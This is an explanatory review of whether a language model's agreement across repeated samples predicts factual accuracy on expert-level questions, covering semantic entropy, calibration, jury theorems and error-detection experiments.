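# Whether a language model's self-consistency shows how factually reliable it is on expert-level questions

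## What self-consistency measures and what reliability means

In research on large language models, self-consistency is how much a model's repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. The answers can differ because the model writes text one fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random. Researchers can measure self-consistency without knowing the correct answer, by asking the question ten or fifty times and counting how many answers match. They can then take a high count as a sign that the answer is correct.

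That makes the method attractive for expert questions, where few people have the expertise and time to check an answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes this problem in science, where AI systems can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that checking remains laborious because every reader has to reconstruct the argument afresh. Readers can't rely on how plausible an answer looks, since wrong answers look plausible too. Experts also make mistakes when they check. To test how unreliable expert checking is, *DeepFact* (2026) gave PhD-level specialists claims from AI-written research reports and hid among them claims whose correctness was already known.

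A user wants to learn from the count how factually reliable the model is, meaning how often its answers are true over some stated set of questions. Measuring that directly requires an answer key, which has to come from experts and can itself contain errors. Self-consistency can be measured from the model's outputs alone, but a consistent model can still be unreliable because it can repeat a mistake.

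### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every candidate token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

An agreement rate means little without the sampling temperature, because changing the temperature changes the rate even if the model and question stay the same. Suppose a question can be answered with a single token, and three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The top answer's expected share of the samples is then 60%. It rises to about 78% at temperature 0.5 and nearly 100% close to zero. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), warns that sampling at high temperatures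 can exaggerate a model's inconsistency by making it produce tokens it would normally avoid.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. They noticed that the share of solutions ending in that answer correlated with accuracy on school mathematics problems, and suggested using that share to estimate the model's uncertainty.

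### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is easy on a multiple-choice test, where two answers match if they have the same letter. Free text is harder because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris. The paper uses another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment, after finding that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

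The grouping procedure can split answers that belong together or merge different ones. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The procedure put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account from the same Oxford group, gives an example of the merging error. On a question about what encephalitis inflames, the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", which are different answers. Merging is probably the worse fault for expert questions, which are full of near-synonyms, because it can put a right answer and a wrong one in the same group. OATML recommends looking through real examples before relying on the method.

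### Agreement and semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues discuss the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. They describe a model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant. Suppose that ten samples split into six for G12C, three for G12D and one for some other protein.

Agreement is the share of samples in the largest group:

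agreement = samples in the largest group ÷ all samples = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

Semantic entropy takes the smaller groups into account as well. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the samples in each group, the count-based formula, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning.

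Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer, G12D. Agreement is then 1 and entropy is 0, the best possible scores on both measures, because neither formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

Agreement and entropy usually move together, but a model whose ten answers split 6 to 4 and a model whose answers split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same agreement, 0.6, with entropies of 0.67 and 1.23. Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens. Some companies do not expose those probabilities, and for such models the researchers use the plain counts, which worked about as well in their tests.

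In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) distinguishes agreement from two quantities that require an answer key. Sample accuracy is the share of samples that are correct. Majority-correctness is 1 if the most common answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In the 6, 3, 1 split, if G12C is the right answer, agreement and sample accuracy are both 0.6 and majority-correctness is 1. If G12D is right instead, agreement is still 0.6, but sample accuracy is 0.3 and majority-correctness is 0.

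Small samples inflate agreement. The largest group is partly the largest by luck, so its share tends to overstate the true probability of the most likely answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves this for models that read the same chart in several drawing styles, and the argument applies equally to independent repeated samples. If a model guesses evenly among four options, two samples match a quarter of the time, giving agreement of 1, and otherwise give 0.5, so agreement averages 0.625 when the true figure is 0.25. The paper corrects this by counting the pairs of samples that match. The share of matching pairs averages 0.25 for the guessing model and is 0.4 for the 6, 3, 1 split (18 of 45 pairs). It estimates the chance that two new samples agree, which is slightly different from the probability of the most likely answer. As the number of samples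 grows, both measures settle on values that don't depend on which answer is correct.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) compares a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. It defines a self-consistent error as a case where the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. This strict definition excludes wrong answers that vary at all (scattered errors), including some that most people would consider stable. If each sample has a 95% chance of repeating the mistake, all 15 will repeat it only 46% of the time.

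Studies also differ in which answer they mark as right or wrong. Some mark the majority answer, others a separate answer from a low temperature:

| Study | Samples per question | Temperature | Answer that counts as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model | Majority answer |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 1 | One extra answer at temperature 0.1 |
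| Tan and colleagues | 15 | 0.5 | One extra answer at temperature 0 |
| Ding | 50 | 1 | Majority answer |

### Other meanings of the term

Novikova and colleagues found that the literature from 2019 to 2025 has no agreed definition of consistency and that some definitions contradict each other. Besides agreement between repeated samples, three other senses are common enough to cause confusion.

Wang and colleagues used "self-consistency" mainly as the name of a voting method, which samples several solutions and picks the most common answer. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's single best-guess solution gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops, while other solutions it sampled reached the correct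 25. Voting works if the right answer is the most common one, however small its lead. The gain in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that a 90% majority deserves more trust than a 50% majority.

Consistency can also mean stability under rewording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of factual relation and checked whether models filled in the same answer each time. The models' consistency was mostly poor. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concerns models that answer a question correctly and then fail a paraphrase of it. Such a model might have an agreement of 1 on each wording but give a different answer to each, so repeatedly sampling only one wording would not reveal the inconsistency. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under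 Ambiguity*, used number sequences with more than one valid continuation to test whether models give the same answer across contexts. Consistency averaged between 67% and 82%, but the models usually still gave substantial probability to alternative answers.

Logical consistency concerns the answers to different but related questions. To be consistent, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules of this kind to test models where humans cannot judge the answers. For example, a strong chess engine changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when a position was rotated or mirrored in ways that should make no difference. A violation proves, without an answer key, that at least one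 of the answers is wrong, whereas disagreement between samples does not prove that the majority answer is wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

### Three uses, and the evidence for each

People use agreement in different ways, and evidence that supports one use may not support another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its agreement is 0.9 and 30 of its majority answers are correct. On the other 50, its agreement is 0.5 and 20 are correct.

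Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often answers with that level of agreement are right on comparable questions. In the example, an answer with agreement of 0.9 is right 60% of the time. Software makes the same decision for many answers when it accepts high-agreement answers automatically or passes the rest to a more expensive model. This decision depends on calibration. A score is calibrated if 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct, 50% of those with a score of 0.5, and so on. Calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each score. The gaps in the example are 0.3 and 0.1, each for half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.2. Scores in real data take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins. Ding cautions that agreement was never a probability, so its calibration error measures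 the error from treating it as one.

A team with time to check 20 answers out of 100 only needs the scores to rank the answers, so that it can check the most likely errors first. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In the example, the 50 correct and 50 wrong answers make 2,500 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 900 pairs (30 × 30) and ties in 1,200, so AUROC is (900 + 600) ÷ 2,500 = 0.60. Stable wrong answers do the most damage here because they come last in the checking order and may never be checked.

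Good calibration and good ranking are separate properties. If the team relabels every 0.9 as 0.6 and every 0.5 as 0.4, calibration error drops to zero but AUROC stays at 0.60. If it gives all 100 answers a score of 0.5, calibration is again perfect, but the scores can't rank the answers.

The remaining use is to estimate accuracy over a whole benchmark. In the example, average agreement is 0.7 and true accuracy is 0.5, so the raw average overstates accuracy by 20 percentage points. The relabelled scores average exactly 0.5, but relabelling them required an answer key for a similar set of questions. Even a correct benchmark estimate doesn't show whether to believe a given answer in physics. Agreement may overstate accuracy in physics and understate it in biology, and these errors can cancel in the total.

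### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

Research on expert questions often uses two benchmarks. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists with or working towards a PhD in the field scored 65% on the full set, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with free use of the web. The best models passed both groups long ago. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, which leaves about seven wrong answers that a warning signal could flag.

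Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from category theory to the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists; 24% are multiple-choice and the rest require an exact short answer. They also report calibration errors, but for a different score, the percentage confidence that a model states when asked, and they square the gaps before averaging and take the root at the end, so that large gaps weigh more. (The example above would come out at 0.22 instead of 0.20.)

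The difference in format affects how to interpret agreement. On GPQA, ten samples spread over four options must put at least three on the same letter, so agreement cannot fall below 0.3, even for a model that guesses blindly. Exact-answer questions on HLE have no such floor, because ten guesses can produce ten different answers. Agreement of 0.4 is close to chance on GPQA, but on an exact-answer HLE question it means that four samples gave the same answer out of a practically unlimited number of possibilities.

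## Theory: when agreement should indicate a correct answer

The usual argument for trusting a repeated answer has three premises. When a model knows the answer to a question, its samples concentrate on that answer. When it doesn't, they scatter. And because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, scattered guesses rarely coincide. So if ten samples do coincide, the model probably knows the answer. ("Knows" is shorthand for having picked up in training the information or skill that the question needs.)

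Similarly, a teacher who sees two pupils make the same odd mistake suspects copying, because wrong answers normally differ. But pupils who all learned from a textbook with a misprint can make the same mistake without copying. A model's samples all come from the same training, so how well their agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how many errors that training contained.

### How well the premises hold

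A model's answers can vary between samples even when it knows the right one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have been trained only to predict text. When these models wrote out their reasoning on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. This happened because a slip anywhere in a long calculation changes the final number. In such cases, agreement underestimates how likely the most common answer is to be right.

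A question also usually has more possible wrong answers than right ones, so the wrong samples can split among several answers and the right answer can win the vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* notes that an answer with 20% of the samples wins if the other 80% all differ from one another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the effect on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%.

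However, only the probable wrong answers matter, and there can be few of them. On a typical problem in the same data, the 256 samples were only as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among about thirteen answers. A model that fails to convert Celsius to kelvin in a chemistry question will reach the same wrong answer each time, even though infinitely many wrong numerical answers may be possible. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) treats identical wrong answers as the worst case, in which the right answer needs more than half of the samples to win.

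The weakest premise is that a model that doesn't know the answer will give inconsistent answers. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same idea for image classifiers, that every image is either so easy that all trained networks label it correctly or so hard that each network picks a label at random. It cites earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal that found this to be false. On a significant fraction of images, the networks were wrong more often than they disagreed, which can happen only if they share wrong labels. Language models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

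### How much a unanimous answer proves

Bayes' rule shows how much these exceptions matter. Write C for "the most common answer is correct" and U for "all samples agree". Then:

P(C given U) = P(U given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(U given C) × P(C) + P(U given not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose a model takes an easy test and answers 80% of the questions correctly in every sample. On another 4% it gives the same wrong answer every time. On the remaining 16% its answers vary between samples, and for simplicity these count as wrong and are never unanimous. The model's answers are then unanimous on 84% of the questions, and 80 ÷ 84, or about 95%, of those unanimous answers are right.

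On a hard test, the same model answers 35% of the questions correctly every time and gives the same wrong answer every time to another 25%. Its answers are unanimous on 60% of the questions, and only 35 ÷ 60, or about 58%, of those unanimous answers are right.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model knows | 80% | 35% |
| Stable wrong answers | 4% | 25% |
| Scattered answers | 16% | 40% |
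| Unanimous answers that are right | 95% | 58% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule separates two reasons for the drop: the hard test has lower starting odds, and unanimity raises them by less. On the easy test, the odds that the model's answer is right before any sampling are 80 to 20, or 4. Unanimity multiplies those odds by the share of right answers that are unanimous divided by the share of wrong answers that are. All right answers are unanimous, but only 4 of the 20 wrong ones are, so the multiplier is 5 and the final odds are 20 to 1. On the hard test, the starting odds are 35 to 65, or 0.54. The multiplier is only 2.6, because 25 of the 65 wrong answers are unanimous, and the final odds are 1.4 to 1.

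Unanimity is still evidence of a right answer on the hard test, since it raises the probability from 35% to 58%. It would stop being evidence only if wrong answers were unanimous as often as right ones. But unanimous answers to easy questions are right 95% of the time, and someone who expected the same on hard questions would badly overestimate their reliability.

Taking more samples helps only with the scattered answers. Suppose each question has four options and the model guesses evenly among them when it scatters. Two guesses match a quarter of the time, and a quarter of those matches are correct by luck. With two samples per question, about 92% of the matching pairs are right on the easy test and about 54% on the hard test. With ten samples, chance matches almost disappear and the figures rise to the 95% and 58% in the table. More samples don't raise them further, because the model repeats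 its stable wrong answers every time.

### What more samples reveal

As a model is sampled more times, the most common answer in the sample is more likely to be the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.35 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over answers that rarely repeat. A single sample is right 35% of the time. The most common answer is right about 36% of the time with ten samples, 21% with 50, 13% with 100 and less than 1% with 500. Accuracy rises slightly at first because voting eliminates the rare answers, which benefits both leading answers. With more samples, the wrong answer wins increasingly often because it is more probable than the right one.

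As the number of samples grows, agreement settles at 0.45 whether the model's most likely answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to tell whether voting is approaching 100% accuracy or 0%.

A bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows how quickly the vote settles. With K samples, m possible answers and a lead of γ for the most common answer over the runner-up, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least:

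1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

If a question has three possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by 0.4, a vote over 60 samples has at least a 98% chance of selecting it. With a lead of 0.1, the same guarantee requires nearly 1,000 samples. The bound is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a question tends to 1 if the right answer is the single most probable one, and to 0 otherwise.

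Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one, however many samples are drawn. Bay and Yearick call this share the "modal ceiling". They contrast it with coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right, which can keep rising as samples are added. In the example above, the probability that at least one of ten samples is right is almost 99%, so an expert who could recognise the right answer would nearly always find it. With 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, Bay and Yearick measured coverage of nearly 100%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 87%.

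### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known theoretical defence of voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors choose between two verdicts, that each juror is right with the same probability above one half, and that they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. List and Goodin's *Epistemic democracy* (2001) extends the theorem to more than two options, where each juror only has to be more likely to vote for the right option than for any other.

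The theorem makes unanimity look very strong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel is right:

1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)^K)

K is the number of advisers, p is each adviser's accuracy, and q is 1 − p. For ten advisers who are each right 60% of the time, the result is about 98%.

This figure doesn't carry over to a language model, because two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their unanimous answers are right. Suppose two models are each right in 60% of their samples on a test of yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on every question. Its samples are seldom unanimous, but when ten of them agree, they are right 98% of the time, as the formula predicts. The second always gives the right answer on 60% of the questions and always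 gives the wrong one on the other 40%. Its samples are unanimous on every question but right only 60% of the time.

The second model does not meet the competence condition, because its chance of being right is below one half on 40% of the questions. Samples for a given question are independent, because the software makes a fresh random draw for each one. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five runs of 256 samples on the competition problems. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from run to run, and the estimated correlation within a problem was 0.0007.

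If the question is not held fixed, the samples are no longer independent. One right sample suggests that the question is easy for the model, so the next sample is probably right as well. Across the same 500 problems, the correlation between two samples' correctness was 0.40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this trade-off between independence and competence (each voter being more likely right than wrong) as a fundamental tension in jury theorems. Jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are independent only given the evidence they share. But given that evidence, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. A model's training and the wording of the question correspond to the shared evidence.

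### Agreeing witnesses

Epistemologists have also asked when agreement between witnesses indicates the truth. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreeing witnesses can establish a claim that no single witness could. Olsson (2003) explains in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* that some coherentists use this case as a model of how beliefs gain justification by fitting together. An old objection to coherentism is that beliefs can fit together perfectly without matching the world.

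*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* starts from a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose two witnesses independently name Smith. If each names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the first witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 30%, and the second raises it to about 62%. Two weak witnesses who agree can provide fairly strong evidence. If both witnesses name suspects at random, their agreement leaves the probability at 10%. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%.

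Agreement between witnesses is evidence of truth only if each witness is somewhat reliable and the witnesses are independent given the truth. Independence here means that once we know the truth, we learn nothing more from one witness's statement about what the other will say. Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) and Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) prove that even under these conditions, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true.

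A model's repeated samples are not independent given the correct answer. For example, sotorasib targets G12C, but if a model's first sample is G12D, that raises the probability that the second will be too, because the same model produces both. Treating ten samples of a stable wrong answer as confirmation is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

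Sampling a model several times is more informative than reading several copies of the same newspaper, because the samples often differ. Their spread shows how strongly the model favours its leading answer, which a single sample can't show. Whether a strongly favoured answer is more likely to be true depends on how well the model is calibrated.

### When agreement equals accuracy

Suppose a model's answer probabilities on each of 100 questions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are calibrated for all three answers. The top answer is then right on 60 questions, the second on 30 and the third on 10. If the model produces enough samples, the top answer is the majority answer and agreement is 0.6 on every question, so mean agreement equals majority-answer accuracy.

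A single random sample is right less often. It has a 0.6 chance of being the top answer, which is right 60% of the time, and so on:

sample accuracy = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

The chance that two samples agree is also 0.46, which is the sum of the chances that both give the top answer (0.6 × 0.6), both give the second (0.3 × 0.3), and both give the third (0.1 × 0.1).

The general proof follows the same steps. We group every possible answer to every question by its probability q. If the model is calibrated, a fraction q of the answers in each group are correct. A sample gives any one of these answers with probability q, so on average each answer adds q × q to sample accuracy. Two samples both give that answer with probability q × q, so it adds the same amount to the chance of agreement. The contributions match for every value of q, so the totals over the benchmark match too.

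The proof for majority answers uses only the top answer to each question. Among questions with agreement c, a fraction c of the majority answers are right, so mean agreement over all questions equals majority-answer accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues proved the identity for two samples after observing something close to it in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different random starting values. On average, a network mislabelled 33.7% of the test images, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 30.7%. Disagreement could have been anywhere from zero, if both networks made the same mistakes, to about twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result also applies to two random predictions from one calibrated classifier. A language model that answers the same question twice fits this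 case, which suggests a way to estimate accuracy without an answer key.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof. They interpret the chance of agreement as "predicted accuracy", the accuracy the model would have if its probabilities were true. Under this interpretation, the theorem almost restates its assumption. They also show that calibration of the top answer alone is not enough for the two-sample identity. In the example above, suppose the top answer is still right on 60 questions but the third answer is right on the other 40. The top answer is as well calibrated as before, but sample accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, while two samples still agree 46% of the time.

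Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. Checking whether a model is calibrated on new questions requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can calculate accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration on data like the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on a collection that included images from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration scores did not explain. The relationship may therefore be useful in practice, but the theorem can't guarantee it on unfamiliar questions.

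Condorcet's theorem and calibration also imply different accuracy for a 60% majority. If the right answer had a probability of 0.6 on every question, every such majority would be right with enough samples, and agreement would greatly understate accuracy. If agreement is calibrated, 40% of those majorities are wrong, and more samples won't correct them. Calibration requires every answer with an agreement of 1 to be right. The stable wrong answers violate this by a little on the easy test (4%) and by a lot on the hard test (25%).

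### Why training might produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of when a language model's agreement should be calibrated. They group the model's answers by meaning and call it semantically calibrated if the probability of its most likely meaning is calibrated. Agreement estimates this probability.

Their explanation starts from how pretraining scores a model. For each stretch of text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that followed. Suppose that on a group of questions with two plausible answers, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696. Lowering the top answer's probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so a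 well-trained model should already give the top answer a probability of 0.6.

The model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts to write, how likely its answer is to have each meaning, though it doesn't have to identify the right answer. To shift probability away from every phrasing of "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved one part of this account, that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty. They assume that pretraining makes every easy reduction, and have only partly proved which reductions are easy. They therefore tested the account on more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answering style, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions covered trivia, harder factual questions and two kinds of mathematics. Nearly all the base models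 were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were about as well calibrated as much larger ones.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can destroy this calibration. Some post-training uses rewards instead of the logarithmic penalty. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its two candidate answers are right 60% and 40% of the time. It averages 0.52 points if it gives them in those proportions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 if it always gives the first. The reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, although that answer is wrong on 40% of such questions. Such training can make a model repeat the same wrong answer where its errors used to vary, even while its accuracy improves.

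The measurements largely fit this reasoning. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses with the usual penalty were better calibrated than a third version, which had also learned from comparisons between better and worse responses (a method called direct preference optimisation) and was significantly miscalibrated. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out.

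Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, removes the other condition, because on a hard problem a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to base models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict the spread of final answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted the spread well were also better calibrated.

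The direction of the error varied. Base models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on mathematics, like those with the weak majorities on GSM8K. Post-trained models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition-level problems. Models may also be overconfident on expert questions, because the systems people use for them normally combine post-training with long reasoning. A correction that fits easy problems could therefore adjust confidence in the wrong direction on hard ones. However, Nakkiran and colleagues tested no graduate-level science questions, so their results can't show whether models are overconfident or underconfident on them.

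The theory also covers only questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common human misconceptions, where a false answer may be the one that people most often write. How benchmark questions are selected can cause a similar problem. If the organisers keep only questions that a calibrated model gets wrong, its accuracy on them falls to zero while its agreement stays the same. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. The effect on other models is less certain, because nearly all the base models that answered directly were calibrated on SimpleQA, although its creators chose questions that were hard for two OpenAI models.

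Researchers therefore can't work out from theory how often a model gives stable wrong answers to expert questions. Suppose they sample a model repeatedly and find that its answers are unanimous on 60% of questions. The unanimous answer could be right on 57% of all questions and wrong on 3%, in which case a unanimous answer is 95% likely to be correct. It could also be right on 35% and wrong on 25%, in which case the likelihood is 58%. The samples would look the same in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only by using questions with known answers.

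## Error-detection experiments on general knowledge questions

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out how often unanimous answers are wrong, so most began with trivia and school-level problems, whose answers are easy to check. In a typical experiment, the model gives a main answer to each question, and a person or a program marks it right or wrong against the answer key. The model then answers the same question several more times, and the researchers turn those samples into a score, such as agreement or semantic entropy, without using the key. They then check whether right answers score as more consistent than wrong ones, usually by calculating AUROC.

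### School mathematics and trivia

Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They had expected this because several correct methods can lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. They also tested whether weighting each of PaLM-540B's solutions by its length-adjusted probability would improve the vote. The weighted vote got 74.1% of the problems right, against 74.4% for a plain count. The weights made little difference because the model gave its solutions nearly equal probabilities, whether they were right or wrong. The probability of a single solution therefore did not indicate accuracy in the way that agreement between solutions did.

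Samples can agree on a right answer and still contain bad reasoning. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM-540B correctly answered no in two of the samples that Wang and colleagues print, but one of these compared the populations of two Albanys using figures that weren't exactly correct.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy so that researchers could run this kind of test on free text. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If we treat these as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94. If we group the two versions of Paris, it falls to 0.33, which better reflects how strongly the model favours Paris.

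They tested the measure on open models from the OPT family with between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which the model had to answer from memory. CoQA consists of questions about a paragraph that the model could read. The 30-billion-parameter model got 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions right. Its ten samples per question varied more when it was wrong:

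| Dataset | Distinct meanings when right | Distinct meanings when wrong | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, counting the different meanings worked almost as well as calculating the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues also found that a sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate, and lower ones left too little variation to measure. The Oxford group later found bugs in how its code handled tokens. Farquhar and colleagues write that the bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

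### Semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test in *Nature* in 2024. They used three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, real Google searches, the life sciences and elementary mathematics. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

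The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and added up the probabilities in each group. They then rescaled these totals to sum to 1 and calculated their entropy.

LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave answers about the function of the protein STARD10 that ranged from regulating cell movement to breaking down lipids. These answers fell into separate groups, so the entropy was high, and the model's main answer was wrong. The model correctly answered Portugal every time it was asked which country has fado as its national music.

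Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, higher than the three other detectors the researchers compared it with. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691. P(True), which averaged 0.698, shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "true" to predict whether that answer is correct. The third detector, a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text), averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

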